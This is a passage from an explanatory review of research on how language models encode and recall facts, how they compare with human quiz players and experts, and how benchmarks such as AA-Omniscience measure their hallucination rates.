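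One likely reason is that a model learns only to predict what comes next. A sentence that starts with Oasis and ends with the Boardwalk trains the model to get from the band to the club, but does little to make it attach the band's name to "Boardwalk". Other researchers have blamed the course of training, or text's tendency to mention a pair in one order. Paris and France are an easy case because many pages mention them in both orders.

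### The WikiProfile study

Allen-Zhu and Li controlled all of their models' training data, which outsiders cannot do for commercial models. Calderon and colleagues therefore built tests that need only a model's answers. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. Two questions test encoding. In one, the model has to continue the opening of the Wikipedia article, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. In the other, it reads the same passage and then answers a direct question. Four questions test knowing, without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, and in each pair one stays close to the article's wording while the other sounds like ordinary speech. The last four questions are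 multiple-choice versions of these four.

Each model answered every question eight times. The grade for a question q is g(q) = c / (c + i), where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. This leaves out the few answers that an automatic grader could not mark either way. A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four questions that test knowing. The researchers tested encoding only with thinking off, and knowing with thinking both on and off. Combining these results gives five profiles.

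| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

The 13 models ranged from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and gave more than 4 million answers. The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking. Recall failures made up over 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and a larger share of errors in stronger models.

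Larger models were mainly better at encoding facts. Within the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% of facts to 23%. Recall failures rose, reaching as much as 40% without thinking. Some of that rise follows from the definitions, because a model can only fail to recall a fact it has encoded.

Calderon and colleagues used page views to estimate how rare a fact is. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Earlier research had usually attributed errors on rare facts to missing knowledge. In the largest models, more of these errors seem to come from failing to recall facts the model has encoded.

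Reversed questions were also harder. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the article, and 74% when it ran the other way. But models could often recognise a reversed answer that they could not produce. In multiple-choice form, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

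Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. But the multiple-choice format could also explain their result. When a question asks which band Bobby Paterson helped to form, "Love and Money" is one of the options, so the model can start from each band name and check whether it leads to Paterson, which is the direction it learned. It would then pick the right answer without a stored link from Paterson to the band.

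The headline failure rate also depends on a strict definition of knowing. A model is counted as having encoded a fact if it passes one of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four, so missing a single reversed question can turn a success into a recall failure. The larger models failed only the reversed questions for 40% to 50% of the facts they were counted as not knowing. Someone who asks GPT-5 only direct questions would therefore see fewer failures than the headline rate suggests. The strict definition is a weaker explanation for the gap between rare and popular facts, since both had to meet the same standard.

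None of 104 statistical comparisons between article-like and conversational questions was significant. This doesn't contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, because facts on Wikipedia probably appear elsewhere in many wordings. It is also compatible with the results of Elhelo and colleagues, who changed the model's task, not just the phrasing.

The study covers only Wikipedia, whose facts are relatively prominent and which developers probably favour in training. A hospital's internal rules or the history of a small village might not be in the weights at all. The study also defines encoding and knowing only as passing certain tests. A long passage might help a model guess a name, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. The test for knowing covers only two wordings and two directions of a single-step fact, though someone might ask about it in many other ways.

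### Why thinking helps with a one-step question

Written working can help a model recall a fact, such as the name of the club where Oasis first played, though the reason is less obvious than in long multiplication because there is nothing to work out. In WikiProfile, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models trained to think had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

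Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why thinking helps models recall facts, using models whose thinking they could turn on and off. They used two sets of 1,000 questions, mostly single-step, and allowed up to 100 attempts per question. Thinking raised the share of questions that a model got right at least once, in one case nearly doubling it. It did not help more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, which suggests that the models were not mainly breaking questions into parts.

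Part of the benefit comes from extra computation, regardless of the text's content, because each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers. The researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%, and on simpler template questions from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the phrase only once helped less. On SimpleQA Verified, filler text helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then became less useful.

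The rest of the benefit of thinking comes from what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, after the way thinking of one concept helps people recall related ones. Without thinking, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. To rule out the effect of extra computation, the researchers extracted the related facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the others with thinking turned off. The model again answered correctly. When given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both question sets, lists of related facts worked clearly better than filler of equal length.

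By listing the earlier kings, the model writes a passage rather like the article openings in WikiProfile's encoding tests. Elhelo and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning may also help by giving the model several routes to the same fact. On questions about which country a landmark is in, switching off the parts of the model for a fact in one format cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the parts for a different format hurt accuracy more when the model reasoned first than when it answered directly.

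A model can also prime itself with errors. Gekhman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash web search and had it check the facts in each piece of its own thinking. On the template questions, 71% of the answers were right when every checked fact was correct, but only 32% when at least one was false. On SimpleQA Verified, the figures were 41% and 26%. Hard questions probably produce more errors in both the thinking and the answers, which would explain some of the difference. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the gap was smaller but still there.

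Models do not automatically think in the way that most helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models already trained to reason recalled more when the prompt also told them to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics. Its explanation is that any thinking that brings up the fact can help recall, even if it is not a logical argument.

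Calderon and colleagues compare this to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person is sure of knowing a word but can't produce it. People often recover the word by thinking of related things or of where they learned it. The researchers do not claim that models work like human memory, and the comparison leaves out a central part of the experience, which is that the person can tell the word is missing. The WikiProfile tests do not measure whether a model has any signal that a fact is missing, and the model in the Nepal example simply named the wrong king.

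### Training a model to recall what it already holds

Thinking takes time and computing power, so it would be useful if models could recall more facts directly. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tried to do this with reinforcement learning. They had models answer one-step questions without thinking and rewarded each correct answer. They removed any test question about a fact that also came up in training. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 30% to 46%, and a Qwen model with 72 billion improved from 35% to 50%. Across three smaller models and several question sets, the average gain was about 27% of the original score.

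The training could not have taught the models the facts in the test, so it must have changed how easily they could retrieve them. Before training, the researchers asked each question 128 times. Among the questions that a model got wrong in its standard answer, training corrected about 52% of those where the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 attempts, and 6% to 13% of those where it had never appeared.

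After training, a model did as well in one or two attempts as it had previously done in 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the trained and untrained models were much closer, because training had mainly made rare correct answers more likely to appear on the first try. Questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 attempts before training made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. Over the many more attempts made during training, the model occasionally answered one correctly, and the reward made that answer more likely.

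Researchers use the term "hidden knowledge" for facts that a model holds but does not state. Some of the evidence comes from a model's internal numbers, which can indicate the right answer even when the model fails to produce it in a great many attempts. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may only need the right context to state such facts. Yang and colleagues' results fit that view, but one right answer in 256 attempts is weak evidence that a model holds a fact, because guessing will sometimes succeed when a question asks for a country or a year. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the count as a measure of how easily the model produces an answer, not as proof that it stores the fact.

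The method barely helped on SimpleQA, where the models' scores started at around 4% to 5%. None improved by as much as one point, and the Llama model got slightly worse. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of rewards, since a model that almost never answers correctly gives the training almost no successes to reinforce.

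## Do AI systems answer factual questions better than people?

Language models now usually get more factual questions right than people who answer the same questions. The size of the lead depends on who the people are, what the questions are like and whether there is a penalty for wrong answers.

### From *Jeopardy!* to quizbowl

The first famous win for a machine came in 2011, when IBM's Watson beat the champion Ken Jennings on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* Jennings later put part of the defeat down to Watson's superhuman speed on the buzzer, according to Carroll (2026), in *Can AI and People Play Nice?*

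Since then Jordan Boyd-Graber, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has worked on quizbowl, a harder game. A "toss-up" question in quizbowl is a paragraph of clues that runs from hard to easy. One starts with a clue about an economist who needed nearly a year to license a small garment workshop, and ends with the clue that he is Peruvian and shares his name with a conquistador (Hernando de Soto). Players can't look anything up, and they can interrupt at any point, so those who need fewer clues have an advantage.

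In May 2019 four former *Jeopardy!* champions beat Boyd-Graber's system, QANTA, by 190 points to 160. QANTA did at least as well as the champions on plain facts, such as the melting point of an element, but had trouble connecting cryptic clues. One of the four thought they would have won about 60% of rematches. People no longer have the lead. As a rough measure, Carroll reports that the system answered about 70% of a recent set of quizbowl questions correctly, compared with about 55% for people.

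Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found a gap of similar size on other questions. They ran two tournaments for 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the bonus rounds, a team of up to three people agreed on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI teammates. The people's first answer was right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI teammate. After the people saw the suggestions, their final answer was right 81.7% of the time. Such a large gain was possible only because the people and the AI agents often got different questions right.

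The player who knows more answers doesn't always win the game, because a wrong interruption loses points. Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, held 93 matches involving 17 human teams and three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and a small Mistral model. For most of a question, the best models were more accurate than all but the top quarter of players. But most people had a better balance of right and wrong interruptions, because the models too often interrupted early with a wrong answer, a difference that a test counting only right answers would miss. In the 2026 tournaments, 29.4% of the AI agents' interruptions were wrong, compared with 20.0% of the people's.

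### Cybersecurity and graduate science

At the 2025 RSA Conference, a large annual cybersecurity event, the organisers invited attendees to compete with 39 language models in a multiple-choice game. RSAC's *Human Experts Can’t Beat Most LLMs at a Cybersecurity Knowledge Competition* gives the results. The game had 625 questions on 21 topics, and 279 people gave 2,439 answers, nearly 33% of which were wrong. Only three models did worse, two of them tiny and the third an early version of Llama. Even on law, their best topic, people got 19% wrong, which is more than the models' 17% on their worst topic, open-source tools.

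These volunteers each answered only about nine questions on average. About half of conference attendees have ten or more years in the industry, but that may not be true of those who chose to play. RSAC does not report whether the players could look things up. It acknowledges that the models' accuracy drops substantially when the same questions come without answer options. People would presumably do worse without options too, so it is unclear how much the format affected the gap.

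GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, provides a stronger test because some of the people tested were experts in the subject of the question. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after allowing for problems that the experts identified afterwards. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

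Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20%. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 96.4% for Gemini 4 Argon from a run in October. The top scores on the two sites differ by about two questions, so the test can hardly separate the best models any more. Artificial Analysis now lists it under "legacy evaluations" on its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page.

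Comparing 96% with 65% is misleading because the human figure is for the full set rather than Diamond. Diamond includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Those experts therefore scored 100% on Diamond by construction, so their score can't be used to predict how other experts would do. New experts would probably score above 65%, since the selection should have removed many flawed questions, but below 100%, because some of the original correct answers must have been lucky. The best models probably outscore a typical expert in the expert's own field, but by less than 31 points. Many of these questions also require several steps of reasoning, so memory alone can't explain the lead.

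### How CAIMIRA separates skills

A total score does not show whether people and machines are good at different kinds of question. *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find out. Its method, CAIMIRA, takes a record of who answered which questions correctly and infers the skills that would best explain it.

CAIMIRA builds on item response theory, a statistical method for designing exams. In the simplest version, player i has a skill s<sub>i</sub>, question j has a difficulty d<sub>j</sub>, and the probability of a right answer is

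p = σ(s<sub>i</sub> − d<sub>j</sub>), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

If skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. This version has an obvious weakness, which is that it ranks all players on one scale. Someone who is better than you at history has to be better at science too. CAIMIRA instead gives each player several skills, and gives each question a difficulty for every skill. Each question also has a set of weights r<sub>jk</sub>, which add up to 1 and express how relevant each skill k is:

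p = σ( Σ<sub>k</sub> r<sub>jk</sub> (s<sub>ik</sub> − d<sub>jk</sub>) ).

Suppose a thermodynamics question has a weight of 0.8 on science and 0.2 on interpreting indirect clues. A player's skill is 2 above the question's difficulty in science and 1 below it in interpreting indirect clues. The weighted sum is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, which gives the player about an 80% chance of answering correctly.

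The researchers let an algorithm determine the skills by adjusting all the numbers until the predicted probabilities fitted the recorded answers as well as possible. It calculated each question's weights and difficulties from the question's text, the correct answer and a Wikipedia summary, so the method also works for questions that nobody has answered yet. Using more than five skills barely improved the predictions. Gor and colleagues then named each skill after the question features, such as subject, that went with a high weight on it. These names are interpretations, and someone else might have chosen different ones.

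The data consisted of more than 300,000 answers from 155 quizbowl players and about 70 systems, which ranged from simple Wikipedia search programs to GPT-4 Turbo. Each of the 3,042 items was made up of the first clue or clues of a quizbowl question.

| Skill | Typical question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive recall | Describes a fictional character or plot without giving names | People ahead of GPT-4 Turbo; most systems did badly |
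| History and events | Asks who died from a crossbow bolt while besieging a certain castle | Large language models often ahead of people |
| Scientific facts | Asks about a concept from a particular science | People and large models both did well |
| Cultural records | Asks which well-known author, composer or leader did something | Relatively easy questions |
| Complex semantics | Describes a popular event in long, intricate sentences | Search programs found the right page; models without search or a large store of facts struggled |

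In abductive recall, a player has to infer what would best explain the clues and then remember its name. The hardest items were mostly of this kind and had only one clue.

The method may partly explain people's lead here. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so the researchers combined many of them into artificial players, each made up of 5, 10 or 15 people, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A group like that can draw on several specialists. Compared with individuals rather than groups, GPT-4 Turbo did equally well on complex abductive questions. The results may also be biased in the models' favor, because the questions had been public since 2011 and may have been in the training data.

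### Has people's lead on indirect clues survived?

People's advantage over AI systems had at least shrunk by 2026. In tournaments run by Gor, Sung and colleagues, the question writers targeted the weaknesses of both sides, including the models' trouble with indirect references, and the AI agents still beat the people by about 17 points overall. In the toss-up rounds, teams could silence an AI teammate, and they did so up to 30% more often on topics where the agents did worse, such as music, spatial reasoning and links between fields. This suggests that people were still better at some kinds of question, although the study did not separately score abductive questions, which require inferring the best explanation from clues.

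Sung and colleagues found a clearer weakness in slightly older models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did well when a clue contained a distinctive name, such as a protein associated with telomeres, but badly when it described something without naming it, such as a piece of music by Ravel. One question mentioned a trip that Alice Walker made to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston, a local author. Human players gave the correct answer, Alice Walker, but GPT-4 answered Zora Neale Hurston. It had apparently picked the name most closely associated with the place. The question writers had revised their clues until GPT-3.5, an earlier model, got them wrong, so models would probably do better on ordinary questions.

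The best evidence that people still lead comes from the Russian quiz game *What? Where? When?*, in which a team has one minute to solve a riddle-like question. Kuznetsova, Byzov and colleagues (*Do Open Large Language Models Know What, Where, and When?*, 2025) gave 2,600 of these questions to 14 open models and compared their scores with those of teams on a quiz website. The average team got 45.8% right. The best model, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, got 32.4%.

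A question's difficulty for people correlated only weakly with its difficulty for Qwen (about 0.19). One question asked what event, in two words, led a prisoner serving a life sentence to demand his release. Almost 97% of teams answered "clinical death", since a man who has died could argue that he has served a life sentence. Qwen answered "Constitutional Court". But Qwen correctly answered a question that no team got, which asked for the name shared by a 1974 work and the chess.com award for a player's first checkmate with a queen, "Killer Queen".

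Kuznetsova and colleagues warn that an average over many teams is not strictly comparable with one model's score. The result is also a year old and does not cover proprietary models. Those might have lost too, since on an older Russian quiz set Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 53% of the answers exactly and the best open model 44%, compared with 64.5% for people. Newer models may do better, because reasoning made a large difference in the test, where Qwen's non-reasoning counterpart scored only 20.3%. The researchers also limited each answer to 2,000 tokens at first, allowed 1,000 more after each failed attempt, and counted a missing answer as wrong. A late-2026 model with a higher token limit would surely score above 32.4%, but it is unknown whether it would beat the teams.

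### What the advantage consists of

No individual can match the breadth of the best models' knowledge. On GPQA, a set of questions from three sciences, skilled people from outside a field scored about half as much as those within it, even with access to the web. The best models score about 95% across all three sciences.

The models are also fast. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took about 66 seconds per question on GPQA Diamond, compared with more than half an hour for the non-experts on the full set. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o only the first quarter of the text of 3,968 questions from a Japanese quiz app. It still got 44.2% right, slightly above the app users' average of 41.6%. But good players can sometimes be quicker. In the 2026 quizbowl tournaments, a person answered 17.9% of the toss-up questions before any AI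 agent interrupted.

AI systems can answer difficult questions for much less money than people can. Gemini used about 7,700 tokens per GPQA question, which costs the user about nine cents at $12 per million output tokens. Half an hour of a person's time costs $5 even at $10 an hour, more than 50 times as much, though a person would not need half an hour for most everyday questions.

The weakest part of the models' advantage over people is its consistency across fields. The models beat people on all 21 topics at the RSA Conference, but all of them belong to one profession. On the Japanese questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 96.6% when the answer had its own Wikipedia article to 87.3% when it had no entry, while people's scores barely changed. One question asked for a portable light, used for camping, whose name comes from the Greek word for "torch". Two-thirds of people knew it was a lantern,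 but GPT-4o often answered "torch".

In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) found larger gaps when they tested 30 open models on 8,640 French quiz questions. The models did best on subjects such as history and geography and worst on music, films, celebrities and news. All 30 gave the correct diameter of a golden sphere in Auroville, an Indian town, but only four identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant.

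In a pilot study, five French speakers answered questions on the models' six best and six worst topics. The models outscored the people only on their best topics. People's scores fell gradually as the questions got harder, but the models did little better than guessing on their worst topics, even on beginners' questions. A person's success on hard questions therefore suggests they can answer easy ones, while a model can answer obscure questions in one area and fail basic ones in another. The human lead on the worst topics is less informative, because the researchers chose those topics for the models' low scores. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Larger ones did better overall, but a gap remained between subjects.

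### How fair is the comparison?

A large model's training text would take a person thousands of lifetimes to read, but access to text alone does not explain the model's advantage in these contests. The GPQA non-experts could use the web and still scored only 34%, because they also had to understand the subject. How a model came to know an answer makes no difference to someone who just wants the answer, but it matters when interpreting a high score. A person who knew as much as a model after seeing a tiny fraction of the text would be a much better learner.

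The comparison depends heavily on which people are tested. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the complete Japanese questions, 53 points above the human average, which is the largest gap in any of these studies. But the skill of the app's users is unknown, and they were playing a buzzer game in which they could answer before the question was finished, while GPT-4o had the full text. With half of the text, it scored 76.0%. In the matches run by Sung and colleagues, all the human players were experienced, but only the strongest clearly beat the best models. An average from volunteers or app users can't show how a model compares with the best people.

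The human average at the RSA Conference also doesn't show how a model compares with specialists on their own subject, because it combines the answers of people who work on a topic every day with those of people who last studied it years ago. A specialist in security law may well have made far fewer errors on law than the 19% average. Of the tests described here, only GPQA matched experts to their fields, and it used multiple-choice questions with one settled answer. RSAC points out that the problems cybersecurity professionals have to solve are seldom that clear.

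## How often are their answers from memory wrong, and on which questions?

A model can beat most people at a quiz and still give many wrong answers. Someone who relies on it for facts needs to know how often it gives a false answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Most quiz scores don't separate wrong answers from admissions of not knowing, but AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures them separately.

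### How the test works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the test, released in November 2025. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the faulty ones. For example, it narrowed a question about remoteness of damage in contract law to a Privy Council case decided in 2020, because many cases have dealt with the subject. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, because the question tested a detail of one source rather than knowledge of programming.

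The researchers wanted questions that only an expert could answer. They tested the questions on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

The model is instructed to give just the answer, and told that it is better to admit not knowing than to get the answer wrong. Another model then compares the reply with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. The fourth grade, abstention, applies if the model says it can't be certain without checking, or if it hedges a guess. For example, a model that says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, gets neither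 credit nor penalty, although Ginet is right.

### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. The test has three measures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets zero.

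The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, though people often misread it as the share of all answers that are wrong. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (Artificial Analysis, April 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model so far, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (86% of 43%). The other 6% were partial answers or abstentions. The net score should then be 57 − 37 = 20, which is the figure in *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*.

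Any two of the measures determine the third. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, as it stood on 1 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had 68% right and a net score of 46, so 22% of its answers were wrong. Its hallucination rate was therefore 22/32, or about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If A is its accuracy as a fraction, then

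A − 0.11 × (1 − A) = 0.54, so A = 0.65 / 1.11 ≈ 0.59.

It got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and abstained or gave a partial answer on more than a third of the questions.

Which of these two models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score adds one point for a correct answer and subtracts one for an error. With a penalty of half a point, which Jackson and colleagues consider for a future version, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon would be about level, at 57 and 56. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 would score much higher. But a doctor checking a drug interaction might subtract five points for an error, and then Fable 5.1 would score −42 and Gemini 4 Carbon 36. In its overall index of model ability, Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and hallucination rate separately and gives accuracy twice the weight (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

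A user reading an answer may care most about what share of the answers a model gives are wrong, which the leaderboard doesn't show. Ignoring partial answers, this share was about 39% for GPT-5.5 on the original questions. On version 1.1, it was 24% for Fable 5.1 and 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing most of the answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the November leaderboard, 4%, but it was not among the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. At the test's launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26%, but it got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36.

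The hallucination rate can rise while errors fall. GPT-5 had a rate of 81%, slightly lower than GPT-5.5's, but it gave more wrong answers (about 49%) because it answered only 39% correctly.

### What has changed since late 2025

When the test came out, only three models scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. All the others were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro soon became the fourth, scoring 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best score on the same version, 44, according to an Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

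The table gives results on the original version. Where Artificial Analysis published only two of the measures, the other figures follow from the formulas.

| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 36% | 26 |
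| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 19% | 51% | 44 |

OpenAI's models reduced their wrong answers first by recalling more and then mainly by abstaining more. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the share of right answers rose by 18 points and the share of wrong ones fell by 12, although GPT-5.5 was no more willing to abstain. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, right answers rose by only about 6 points while wrong ones fell by 18, so most of the drop in wrong answers came from not answering. Much of this change came between GPT-6 Astra and the model just before it, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% between those two models, while accuracy rose by four points.

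Training on the test questions doesn't seem to explain newer models' higher scores. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original 6,000 questions, and a developer could have trained on them, deliberately or not. But when it compared 86 models on the public and private questions of version 1.1, their net scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public ones. More recent training data can't explain much of the progress either, since fewer than 2% of the original questions depend on information that first appeared in 2025.

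Version 1.1 followed in October 2026. Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, and the new set has 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on it because the questions are harder, so GPT-6 Astra's 44 on the old version and Gemini 4 Carbon's 54 on the new one don't show how far apart the two models are.

### How far the rates apply to ordinary use

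These percentages measure errors on questions chosen because they are hard, and the latest revision made the set harder still, so they don't estimate how often a model is wrong in everyday conversation. People also ask about capital cities and common medicines, and models make far fewer mistakes on those. Comparisons between models may not hold for other questions either. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model that looks reliable on this test may not be reliable on easier or harder questions.

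The test may make the models look more reliable than they are in ordinary use, because they are told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, which few users think to say. Each question also calls for one short fact, so the test doesn't measure errors within longer answers, such as a wrong date in an otherwise correct explanation.

### Fields, fame and popular culture

When AA-Omniscience launched, no model led in all six fields. Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. So a lawyer and an engineer could have had good reason to choose different models. But the published comparison scales scores separately within each field,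 so it doesn't show whether models make more mistakes in law, for example, than in health.

The test also leaves out much of what people talk about, such as music, films, celebrities and news. The open models that Mosolova and Seddah tested on French quiz questions did worst on these subjects. On them, 18 of the 30 models got fewer than half of the questions right, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Even Aya Expanse 32B, one of the strongest models, scored 17 points lower on music than on history.

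The models also did best on questions about the distant past or things that don't change, and worse on questions about the 2000s to the 2020s. Mosolova and Seddah suggest that older facts appear repeatedly in encyclopedias and teaching material, while a news story or a hit song may get less consistent coverage.

A subject's fame seems to matter more than its geography. The models that Mosolova and Seddah tested scored higher on questions about Africa than on questions about Europe. Many of the African questions concerned Ancient Egypt or famous cities, while the European ones included French cheeses, Belgian beers and long-forgotten comedians. This fits the finding of Calderon and colleagues that even Gemini 3 Pro recalls facts from little-read Wikipedia pages much less often than facts from popular ones. However, Mosolova and Seddah tested no commercial models, so their scores don't show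 how often the best systems of late 2026 get such obscure questions wrong.

### Local culture in other languages

The AA-Omniscience questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers knowledge that such a test misses, with 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote in 11 languages from local sources, on subjects such as customs, beliefs, idioms and history. Each question has one short answer that doesn't change over time. The researchers asked each of 21 models every question five times, in its original language and without search.

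| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 24.9% | 65.3% | 9.8% |

These questions are also harder than average. The writers could try them on commercial models first, and the researchers reviewed any that three test models answered correctly too often. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers, including its own, which may have raised its score a little, but its lead of almost 13 points over GPT-5.5 is probably too large to come from grading alone.

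The results are a reason not to treat a model's hallucination rate as fixed. The rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, the same as on AA-Omniscience. It was 96% for GPT-5.5, compared with 86% on AA-Omniscience, and 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 50%. AA-Omniscience instructs models to admit ignorance, and Gemini may guess much more without that instruction. The questions also differ, so this is only one possible explanation.

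The models mistook one custom, belief or symbol for another in 47% of their errors, confused historical events or dates in 21%, and misunderstood local terms or idioms in 19%. Such mistakes are hard for an outsider to notice, because the answer may be fluent and name a real ritual, but the wrong one.

Chen and colleagues scored each language by combining the share of all questions that a model answered correctly with the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.7 in French and 74.9 in English, but 56.8 in Chinese and 52.8 in Japanese. Each language had its own questions, and the Japanese set contained more difficult questions about history and beliefs, so the lower score doesn't prove that the model is worse at recalling facts about Japan than about France.

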